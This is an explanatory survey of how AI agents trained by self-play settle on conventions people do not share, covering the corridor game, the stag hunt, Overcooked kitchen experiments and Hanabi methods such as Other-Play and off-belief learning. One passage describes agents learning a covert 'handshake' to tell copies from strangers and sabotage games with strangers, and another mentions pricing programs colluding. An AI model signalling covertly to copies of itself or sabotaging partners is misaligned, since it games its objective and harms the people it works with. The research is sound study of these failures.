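# When AI agents play a different equilibrium from the one people expect

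## What it means to play a different equilibrium from the one expected

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Theorists call any such situation a game, including chess, two cars meeting at a junction and a wage negotiation. Many games have several stable outcomes, and people usually reach one because they share an expectation about who yields, what a hint means or which split is fair.

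An AI agent, a software system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, can enter such a game without sharing the expectation. Even if the agent is competent and its designers mean well, the result can still be a collision or a failed deal. The agent's counterpart is the person or other agent it interacts with, and each one's choices affect the other's result.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

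The central definitions come from John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which describes a finite game by its players, a finite list of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of play, which in the small games below is a single move. Players may also randomise over their moves.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given forecast of what the others will do. If a walker in a corridor forecasts that the person coming the other way will keep right, the best response is to keep right too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Each strategy in it is a best response to what the others actually do, so players who choose sensibly can still miss an equilibrium if their forecasts are false.

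Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Some games have more than one, including a game in which two people walk towards each other in a corridor. Each can keep to their own right or their own left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same side and bump. Let a clean pass be worth 1 to each and a bump 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the walker whose moves label the rows.

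| | Other keeps right | Other keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria. There is also a third, in which each walker tosses a coin and they bump half the time. When a game has several equilibria, the problem of which one gets played is called equilibrium selection. Payoffs sometimes help with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a game in which two players get 10 each by matching on one option and 1 each by matching on another. Both matches are equilibria, but sensible players would surely converge on the 10. Payoffs don't help in the corridor, because matching on the right and matching on the left give the same payoff.

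### Conventions, focal points and self-play

People still get down corridors, mostly by convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out. A regularity is a convention in a population if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms. There must also be another regularity that would have worked if people had conformed to it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right in the United States is the usual example.

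Lewis's definition refers to a population, which matters when a machine is introduced. Office workers have years of evidence that other office workers keep right, but no evidence about whether a new delivery robot does.

Where no convention exists, people can still use a focal point, an option they choose without communicating because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central station. Any other place would have worked equally well if both had chosen it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that focal points depend on labels whose meaning comes from a shared past. Without such labels, two strangers who must each pull one of ten identical levers,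 and who earn a point only if they pull the same one, can expect 0.1 points.

The lever game also shows what can go wrong in training. Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play means testing it with partners it didn't train with. Hu and colleagues trained agents by self-play on a version of the game in which nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed entirely to coordinate in cross-play with agents from other training runs. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers could both single out, but agents trained by self-play to get the top score pass it over because it is worth less. The researchers call the ability these agents lacked zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practice or prior agreement.

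Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found the same thing in simulated traffic. Ten vehicles moved about a grid, earning 1 for reaching a destination and losing 5 for hitting one another. Across 20 training runs two conventions emerged, keeping left and keeping right, and a vehicle trained under one did worse in traffic that followed the other. Twenty observations of local driving, two for each vehicle, were enough to steer training towards the local convention, but far too few to produce a competent driver by imitation alone. Self-play had therefore taught the vehicles almost everything about driving except which equilibrium to play. The method assumes that the locals have already settled on an equilibrium, which is not always true of people.

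### The stag hunt, where doubt is enough

In the corridor, coordination fails only if the two walkers actually differ, but in other games it fails more easily. In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
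| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, but both do better when they hunt stag. Suppose one hunter is a person and the other is an AI agent, and the person thinks the agent will hunt stag with probability *p*. The person's expected payoff from hunting stag is then 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, while hunting hare gives a certain payoff of 3. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 3/4.

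A person who is 70 percent sure that the agent will hunt stag expects 2.8 from hunting stag, which is less than they would get from hunting hare, so they hunt hare. The agent may have been ready to hunt stag all along, in which case it gets nothing. Doubt also reinforces itself, because an agent that predicts the person will hesitate should hunt hare too, and a person who anticipates this has even more reason to hesitate. Once both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone, so both keep hunting hare.

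The threshold depends on the payoffs. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hunting stag together pays 2 and hunting hare pays 1, so the tipping point is even odds. Game theorists call the better equilibrium payoff dominant and the safer one risk dominant. An early hint that people lean towards safety comes from a game in Nash's 1951 paper. The game has one equilibrium in which both players randomise and two in which neither does. Of those two, the first pays the players 1 and 2, and the second pays them 2 and 1. If the other player does not match, a player who aims at the first loses 1, and a player who aims at the second loses 4. Nash remarked, without giving details, that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the first.

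Learning programs show the same tendency more strongly. Lerer and Peysakhovich put pairs of agents on a small grid where a plant was worth 1 to whoever reached it and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it at once. Ordinary training never produced joint hunting. Early in training the partner is unreliable, so hunting is not worthwhile, and the agents stop trying before they become good at it. The researchers had to change the payoffs to get a partner that hunted. An agent trained with a moderate number of observations of such a partner often learned to hunt too. Because the partner was always another program, these tests show how self-play selects an equilibrium but not how people would respond.

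### Three kinds of mismatch

"The agent did not do what people expected" covers at least three different faults.

The agent may play another equilibrium of the same game. For example, a robot might keep left in a building where the staff keep right. It would work perfectly among copies of itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible when combining one player's part in the first with the other players' parts in the second does not produce an equilibrium. The lever-pullers and the simulated vehicles failed in this way, as do agents that settle through self-play on kitchen routines that people do not share.

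An agent may also play no equilibrium at all. A robot that stops in the middle of the corridor, or veers from side to side because of a noisy sensor, follows no convention. Often, though, the agent is the one that wrongly expects people to play an equilibrium. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, disagree with Lerer and Peysakhovich on this point. If people make mistakes and haven't settled on an equilibrium, it is no use searching for the one that best fits their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues instead used behavioural cloning, training a model to predict and copy the moves recorded in human play, and then trained an agent to do well alongside that model.

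Finally, the agent may have payoffs or beliefs that its counterpart doesn't know about. If the robot's map wrongly shows a cabinet along the right-hand wall, keeping left is its best response given that belief, and the person who expected it to keep right has misjudged which game it is playing. In the stag hunt, an agent whose owner values a hare at 5 will never hunt stag, however much it trusts its partner.

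People also hide payoffs from one another, but they can at least guess at a stranger's aims by consulting their own. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that classical game theory tacitly relies on this by giving every player the same psychology of beliefs and desires. Hila holds that this assumption cannot extend to people dealing with AI. The argument is conceptual and rests on no measurements, so learning how far an agent's aims differ from what people suppose requires observing particular agents.

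Any of these three faults could cause a single bump in a corridor. They often occur together, but each needs a different fix. Scores from self-play and cross-play help to separate them. An agent that does well with its copies and badly with competent strangers is probably playing a different equilibrium, and showing it a few samples of local behaviour may fix this. An agent that does badly with everyone has a more basic problem. Hidden payoffs are harder to detect from scores because the agent may be doing very well by its own measure. In that case, it helps to tell the counterpart what the agent is trying to achieve.

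### Why chess and poker are exempt

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker without sharing any human convention. This was possible because these games are zero-sum, at least when two people play, which means that whatever one side wins the other loses.

Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any player can switch to their strategy from another equilibrium while the others keep theirs, and the result is still an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games always have this property. To prove this, let *u* be the first player's payoff, so the second player receives −*u* and wants *u* to be low. Suppose (*s*, *t*) and (*s*′, *t*′) are both equilibria.

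- Because *s* is a best response to *t*, *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *t*).
- Because *t*′ is the second player's best response to *s*′, *u*(*s*′, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *t*′).
- Together these give *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *t*′). Exchanging the roles of the two equilibria gives *u*(*s*′, *t*′) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*′) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*).

All four numbers must therefore be equal. The pair (*s*, *t*′) is also an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by leaving it could also have gained by leaving one of the original two. If the agent has learned one equilibrium and its human opponent another, both still receive the same payoffs as if they had learned the same one. Nash's earlier note, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, states that any two equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs, and that this need not hold in general.

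An equilibrium strategy in these games also protects the player who uses it against an opponent who does not play one. The opponent's best reply holds the first player to *u*(*s*, *t*), so any other reply leaves the first player with at least as much. An agent that has failed to learn an equilibrium strategy lacks this protection and can lose badly. The protection also does not extend to games with three or more players, even when their gains and losses sum to zero.

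The corridor game has neither property. If one walker plays "keep right" from one equilibrium and the other plays "keep left" from the other, they collide. *Non-Cooperative Games* includes the same game, with a harsher penalty, among its unsolvable examples. Each player gets 1 if they match and −10 if they don't.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects a payoff of 3, but gets 7 because the human blunders. In the cooperative one, the agent expects the human to help reach the outcome worth 8 to both, but the human blunders and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. An opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has prepared for the opponent's best play, while a partner's mistake can hurt an agent that was relying on the partner to play well. A strong record in Go or two-player poker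 is therefore poor evidence of how a self-taught agent will behave with a human partner.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three groups, according to the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but aren't opposed. More exactly, it is any outcome of such a game that the agents could change to make one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

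The corridor example is a case of miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with language models acting as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers deliberately trained the models to clash, and the models, versions of GPT-3.5, are long out of date, so the 77.5 percent failure rate is not an estimate of what would happen on a real road. The test does show that two agents with the same goal can block an emergency vehicle even when each correctly follows the rules it learned.

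Mismatched equilibria also cause conflict. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and different equilibria often favour different players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dropped phone call, where one person must ring back while the other waits. The caller pays for the call and gets a payoff of 1, the one who waits gets 2, and if both ring or both wait they get nothing. Each prefers the equilibrium in which the other pays. The same structure, with much worse penalties, appears in the game of Chicken between two drivers and in bargaining between parties with different ideas of a fair split. Hammond and colleagues list multiple equilibria among the possible causes of conflict. They discuss formal principles for selecting one, but concede that it is contentious whether a "right" equilibrium can always be found.

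The stag hunt falls between the two groups. Both hunters have the same favorite outcome, but they rank the others differently, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 while the partner still gets a hare.

Collusion is further from the subject because the agents coordinate successfully and customers are the ones surprised. The distinction between miscoordination and conflict still matters for forecasts. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except where there is no time to communicate or communicating takes too many resources. They make no such prediction for conflict, where more capable agents may pursue incompatible demands more effectively.

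### Measuring the loss

A party's loss from a mismatch is the value it expected minus the value it got. Two walkers who bump in the corridor lose 1 each. If a person hunts stag expecting 4 and the agent turns out to prefer hare, the person gets 0 and loses 4. If doubt leads both to hunt hare, each gets 1 less than if both had hunted stag, and they may not notice because nothing visibly goes wrong. In Carroll and colleagues' trees, the cooperative blunder causes a loss of 8 − 1 = 7, while the competitive one gives the agent a loss of 3 − 7 = −4, which is a gain.

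This measure is reliable only if the expected score is realistic. An agent that has practised with flawless copies of itself may expect a score that no team with a person in it could reach, so part of the gap reflects ordinary human mistakes rather than mismatched equilibria. To address this, Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate human play, and also trained an agent with that proxy to see how high a score was attainable. The difference between the attainable score and the actual one is the part of the gap that a better-prepared agent could close.

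## Cooking together: agents trained with copies of themselves

Overcooked is a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that have used the game since.

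Two cooks move about a small grid. At each time step a cook can take one step, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A soup needs three onions in a pot, 20 time steps of cooking, a dish, and a trip to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks the same 20 points, so their interests never conflict. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way.
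- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve.
- Coordination Ring is a loop. The cooks must both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, which makes it the corridor game played over and over.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks. One has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and the counter.
- Counter Circuit is a loop around a long counter, and passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

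### Habits that only a copy shares

Self-play rewards an agent for any routine that works with its copy, however arbitrary. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of an agent whose training partner always brought onions from the right. If a person brings them from the left, the agent faces a situation it has never encountered and may not react sensibly.

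Their tests show how much such habits can hurt performance. The table gives the average number of dishes a self-play agent served with each of three partners: a copy of itself, an agent trained alongside a behavioural clone of human players, and an agent trained in a small population of other agents.

| Kitchen | Copy | Clone-trained partner | Population-trained partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 4.36 | 4.51 | 4.36 |
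| Coordination Ring | 3.47 | 2.38 | 2.70 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7.84 | 4.52 | 2.51 |
| Counter Circuit | 5.72 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Forced Coordination | 5.98 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Weak partners explain only part of the drop. In Forced Coordination, the population-trained agent served 4.30 dishes with its own copy, so two agents that were each competent with their own copies served almost nothing when paired with each other.

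### The 2019 experiments

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half the recordings to build a behavioural clone for training agents and the other half to build a human proxy for testing them. They then compared agents trained by self-play, in a population of three, or with the clone. Agents that learned alongside the clone from the start tended to let it do all the work, so in most kitchens the researchers began with self-play and phased the clone in.

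The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they had trouble matching even the score of the clone, which only imitated human moves. Agents trained with the clone did much better with the proxy and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

When self-play agents failed, they appeared not to adapt to their partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited for a soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually stuck to one direction for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Clone-trained agents used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

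In a trial with 60 people, each participant played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Clone-trained agents scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of those two in the remaining kitchens. Their advantage was smaller than when they played with the proxy, probably because people, unlike a clone, learn to work around a rigid partner. It also depended somewhat on the researchers' decision to leave out games in which participants mainly watched or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

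The kitchen also illustrates Carroll and colleagues' argument about zero-sum and cooperative games. Suppose a finished soup is waiting, a second pot needs one more onion, and the person is better placed to fetch it. The agent assumes the person will get the onion and goes for a dish to serve the soup, but the person has also gone for a dish. Because the two share a score, the person's mistake lowers it for both of them. Mixed teams of people and self-taught agents had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the agents' individual skill may explain those results.

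They also considered an alternative to their own explanation. A clone moves erratically, so training with one exposes an agent to more situations, and this might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this was unlikely but suggested testing it by training one agent through self-play across many kitchens and seeing whether the problem goes away.

### Adding a small sample of human play

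Observationally augmented self-play is the method that Lerer and Peysakhovich used to steer their simulated vehicles towards the local driving convention. It starts from a set *D* of recorded situations *s* and the actions *a* that established players took in them. Training adjusts the agent's policy π to increase

expected reward + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*), summed over the pairs in *D*.

The reward term trains the agent to play well. The other term, weighted by λ, increases as the recorded actions become more probable under the policy. When several conventions earn similar rewards, a small contribution from this term can determine which one the agent learns.

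Pushing too hard can create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that matches them. If the designer forces one agent always to choose A, it becomes stable for the other four to choose B. Gradually reducing λ to zero during training avoids this, although a constant λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

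Besides the traffic and stag-hunt tests, the researchers used a game in which a speaker has 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks to approach. The speaker can give each landmark its own symbol in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways, and agents from separate training runs could not understand each other. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker. It failed for the listener, who also has to learn to move, but self-play combined with a fairly small sample worked.

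None of these experiments included a trial with people. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) object in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that such methods make strong assumptions about how people will behave. Programs for the board game Diplomacy use records of human games differently, by staying close to human play while they plan.

### A varied population of partners

Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts by training 32 agents separately through self-play, so that they develop different habits. The researchers keep three snapshots of each agent (untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained) to provide different levels of skill. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from these 96 snapshots. The partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts.

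Training with the snapshots as well as the finished partners more than doubled the agent's average score with a human proxy, from 4.7 deliveries per game to 10.6. Both versions of the agent trained with the same 32 finished partners. Reducing the population to four agents and their snapshots had a smaller effect, lowering the score to 8.4. Practice with less skilled partners seems to have helped more than practice with a wider range of skilled ones.

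In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, although their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

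Every partner in this population tries, with varying skill, to maximise the score. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so the population only learns to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. The agent doesn't know about this person's payoff, and adding more partners who all want the highest score would not reveal it. Yu, Gao and colleagues argue for training partners with varied preferences, including preferences that lower the score.

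### Conventions made to differ on purpose

Separate training runs may also arrive at much the same convention. Sarkar and colleagues therefore train conventions one after another and reward each new one for being incompatible with its predecessors. If π is the new convention and π\* is the earlier one that works best with it, training maximises

*J*(π, π) − α*J*(π, π\*) + β*J*ₘ(π, π\*).

Here *J*(π, π) is the self-play score and *J*(π, π\*) is the cross-play score, which training is designed to lower. The last term prevents a form of cheating that the cross-play term encourages.

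An agent can get a low cross-play score without finding a new way to cook, by detecting partners that aren't copies of itself and sabotaging the game with them. For instance, it might put a plate in an odd place at the start. A copy of itself picks the plate up, and the two cook normally. If the partner leaves the plate there, the agent sabotages the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake.

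Their remedy, mixed-play, works as follows:

1. The game begins with moves chosen at random from the new convention and the earlier one, for both cooks.
2. At a random moment, without notice, both cooks switch to the new convention.
3. Training rewards the agent for the points the pair earns from then on, and *J*ₘ is the expected value of those points.

An agent that sees an untouched plate can no longer conclude that its partner is a stranger, because the same scene can now occur just before a stretch of rewarded self-play. Sabotage would then lower the agent's own score. The method relies on handshakes reducing the agents' reward. If agents can signal without losing reward, they can repeat the handshake at every step and keep telling copies of themselves from strangers.

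The researchers checked this in a simpler game in which two players on a short beam score by landing on the same spot. Stepping off the beam ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16 percent of cross-play games. With β = 0.5, no player did, and the agents got a perfect score with their copies. A β of 1 was too high, and the convention that was meant to be new repeated the old one's moves exactly in 24 percent of games.

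For the kitchens, they generated eight conventions and trained a single agent to handle all of them. Twenty-five people then played with it. In Coordination Ring, people served an average of 3.68 dishes with this agent, compared with 2.08 with a self-play agent and 2.48 with an agent trained without mixed-play. A separate group of eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. In Cramped Room, the new agent's lead over the self-play agent was smaller, with averages of 4.72 and 3.68 dishes.

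The researchers also estimated which of the eight conventions each participant's games in Coordination Ring most resembled. For 20 of the 25 participants, it was the one that plain self-play had found. Yet the self-play agent scored lowest, which suggests that it struggled mainly because people departed from its convention, not because they preferred a different one. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from games with the more flexible agent, which may have influenced how people played. That agent had no memory of the game so far, and one participant complained that it broke up a rhythm they had established.

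### A direct comparison

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested several of these methods with the same 80 people. The teams played Counter Circuit and a harder version with both onions and tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The table gives average team scores.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Onions and tomatoes |
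|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Diverse conventions | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Behavioural clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated partners plus human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Clone training beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. The Fictitious Co-Play population had 8 agents this time instead of 32. But in the 2021 tests, Fictitious Co-Play with a population of 8 still made 9.1 deliveries with the proxy, so size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The diverse-convention method never learned to use tomatoes. It avoids putting both a partner that makes onion soup and one that makes tomato soup in its population, because together they can produce a mess that nobody can clear.

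The last row shows the researchers' own method. It learns a model of how partners vary and uses the model to generate new ones. It then uses a small set of recordings to steer them towards human play. Its lead over clone training in the harder kitchen was not statistically significant.

### Unseen kitchens and unseen partners

In most of the experiments so far, agents trained in the same kitchen where they later met their partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that this explains much of the failure. Coordination with strangers improved when they added situations to training that an unfamiliar partner might create. They attribute most failures in the original game to unfamiliar situations and conclude that the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. This supports the rival explanation from 2019 and is consistent with the finding that training with clumsy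 partners helped in Fictitious Co-Play. A low score in Overcooked therefore does not by itself show that the agent and the person were playing different equilibria.

Jha and colleagues also trained agents by self-play across many generated kitchens, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that these agents cooperated effectively with people, even without varying their training partners. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), agents trained on a selection from 6,000 generated kitchens outscored the agents they were compared with in five unseen kitchens, although their partner was a human proxy rather than a person.

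Training in varied surroundings does not remove conventions entirely. Zhang and colleagues used a game in which two agents score by meeting at either of two goals. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues' method is in effect Fictitious Co-Play across many kitchens. It also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner.

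They then tested it with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agents from Fictitious Co-Play, the diverse-convention method and other single-kitchen methods had trained in those kitchens, while the new agent had seen neither. It still achieved the highest average score, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with a new person in a new kitchen, at least when the kitchen is small and the recipe familiar.

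Programs written by language models now score nearly as well with independently written partners as with their own copies in most of the harder kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a cook's strategy as a program that would work with such partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play. In one kitchen, conventional self-play agents scored 154 with their copies and −55 with agents from other training runs. Agents given symmetry-based training, a method better known from the card game Hanabi, scored 122 and 4. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 in both cases. Some gaps remain in a kitchen where partners must work out a convention during play. Programs by Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120 there, and those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell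 from 214 to 177. It seems unlikely that the models succeeded by recalling the test, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. However, the partners were all programs, and programs written by similar models may make the same choices by default.

When agents play with people, the gap is smaller than in 2019 but remains. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that in a 40-person trial in the original kitchens, teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents. The researchers attribute this to participants' uneven experience with the game. They compared scores with those of a self-play agent paired with its copy, so the shortfall combines beginners' mistakes with any remaining mismatch in expectations.

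## Hints in Hanabi: unstated conventions between people and agents

The two cooks in Overcooked can both see the whole kitchen. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player sees cards that the partner needs to know about, but the rules allow only short hints. Players therefore let a hint mean more than its literal content. If a person and an agent read the same hint differently, they can lose points even if both play sensibly. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, teams of learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero.

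### What a hint can mean

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5. Every card they add scores a point, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player does one of three things:

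- Play a card. If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins the pile. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which wins back a hint token.
- Give a hint, which costs one of eight shared tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every card in the partner's hand that matches.

Losing the third life ends the game, and under the standard rules the score drops to zero. Some experiments let the team keep its points instead, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

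Suppose a player points to one card and says "green". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls the hint's literal content, that the card is green, grounded information. If the pair has agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this". Further conventions can build on that one. For example, a player who does not play a card that their partner has marked as playable may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

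Agents develop codes of this kind in self-play, and an outsider cannot guess them. Hu and colleagues, in their work on Other-Play, examined a mismatched pair in which the first agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Agents trained with this self-play method averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

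### Other-Play: training without arbitrary labels

Other-Play is a change to self-play that stops agents from relying on labels a stranger would not share. In the lever game from the opening section, self-play agents settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, and agents from separate runs choose the same lever about one time in nine. An Other-Play agent picks the tenth lever instead and scores 0.9 points with any partner that reasons the same way.

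To state the objective, let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave the game essentially unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after one of these relabellings. In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine equal levers. If the strategy is "pick lever 3", the relabelled partner is equally likely to pick any of the nine, so the average payoff is 1/9. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same payoff, so choosing it gives an average payoff of 0.9.

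In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so Φ contains the 120 ways of reordering five colours. In each training game, every agent sees the cards through its own random reordering. A code such as "blue means discard" then fails even between copies of the same agent, because one may see as red a card that the other sees as blue.

With Other-Play, the average score between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Hu and colleagues also tried a training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. That task alone raised the score to 17.65, and combining it with Other-Play raised it to 22.07. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from attending to literal facts about the cards, and only part from removing colour codes.

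Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams kept their points if they ran out of lives. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and ran out of lives in 45 percent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used for training, so an agent that scores well in cross-play can still do badly with people. A hand-coded agent designed for people had already averaged about 15 points in 2017, which makes the Other-Play result a smaller advance than it looks.

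Other-Play guarantees that if one designer uses it, a second designer working separately can do no better than to use it too, but human players have not agreed to use it. The method also allows many conventions to remain. For example, an agent can use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", because reordering the colours does not change that code. Ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to be played before a 2, and Other-Play agents consistently came to use rank hints to mean "play this card". *Off-Belief Learning* reports that these agents averaged 4.05 points when paired with an agent that used colour hints for the same purpose.

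In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that Other-Play also has a theoretical gap, because several incompatible strategies can tie for the best score and separate training runs may choose different ones. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result was optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. But zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem did not capture the original aim.

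### Off-belief learning: starting from literal meaning

Off-belief learning deals with conventions more directly. It starts with an agent that reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves, then adds meaning one level at a time.

The method needs a base strategy π₀ and produces a new strategy π₁. At every turn, the agent chooses its move as if π₀ had produced all past moves and π₁ will produce all future ones. For an agent that has seen the history *h*, the value of its position is

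*V*(*h*) = Σ P(*s* | *h*, π₀) · *V*(*s*, π₁), summed over the possible states *s*.

P is the probability the agent assigns to a possible state of the game, including its own cards and anything else it cannot see, assuming earlier moves came from π₀. The other factor is the expected score from that state onward if everyone follows π₁.

At level 1, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player might give a green hint about any green card, so the agent learns only that the card is green, not whether to play it. The agent still expects sensible play from now on, so it has a reason to give hints that a partner can use by taking them literally.

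Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a barrier, tries to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob can also quit, which earns 0.5 points.

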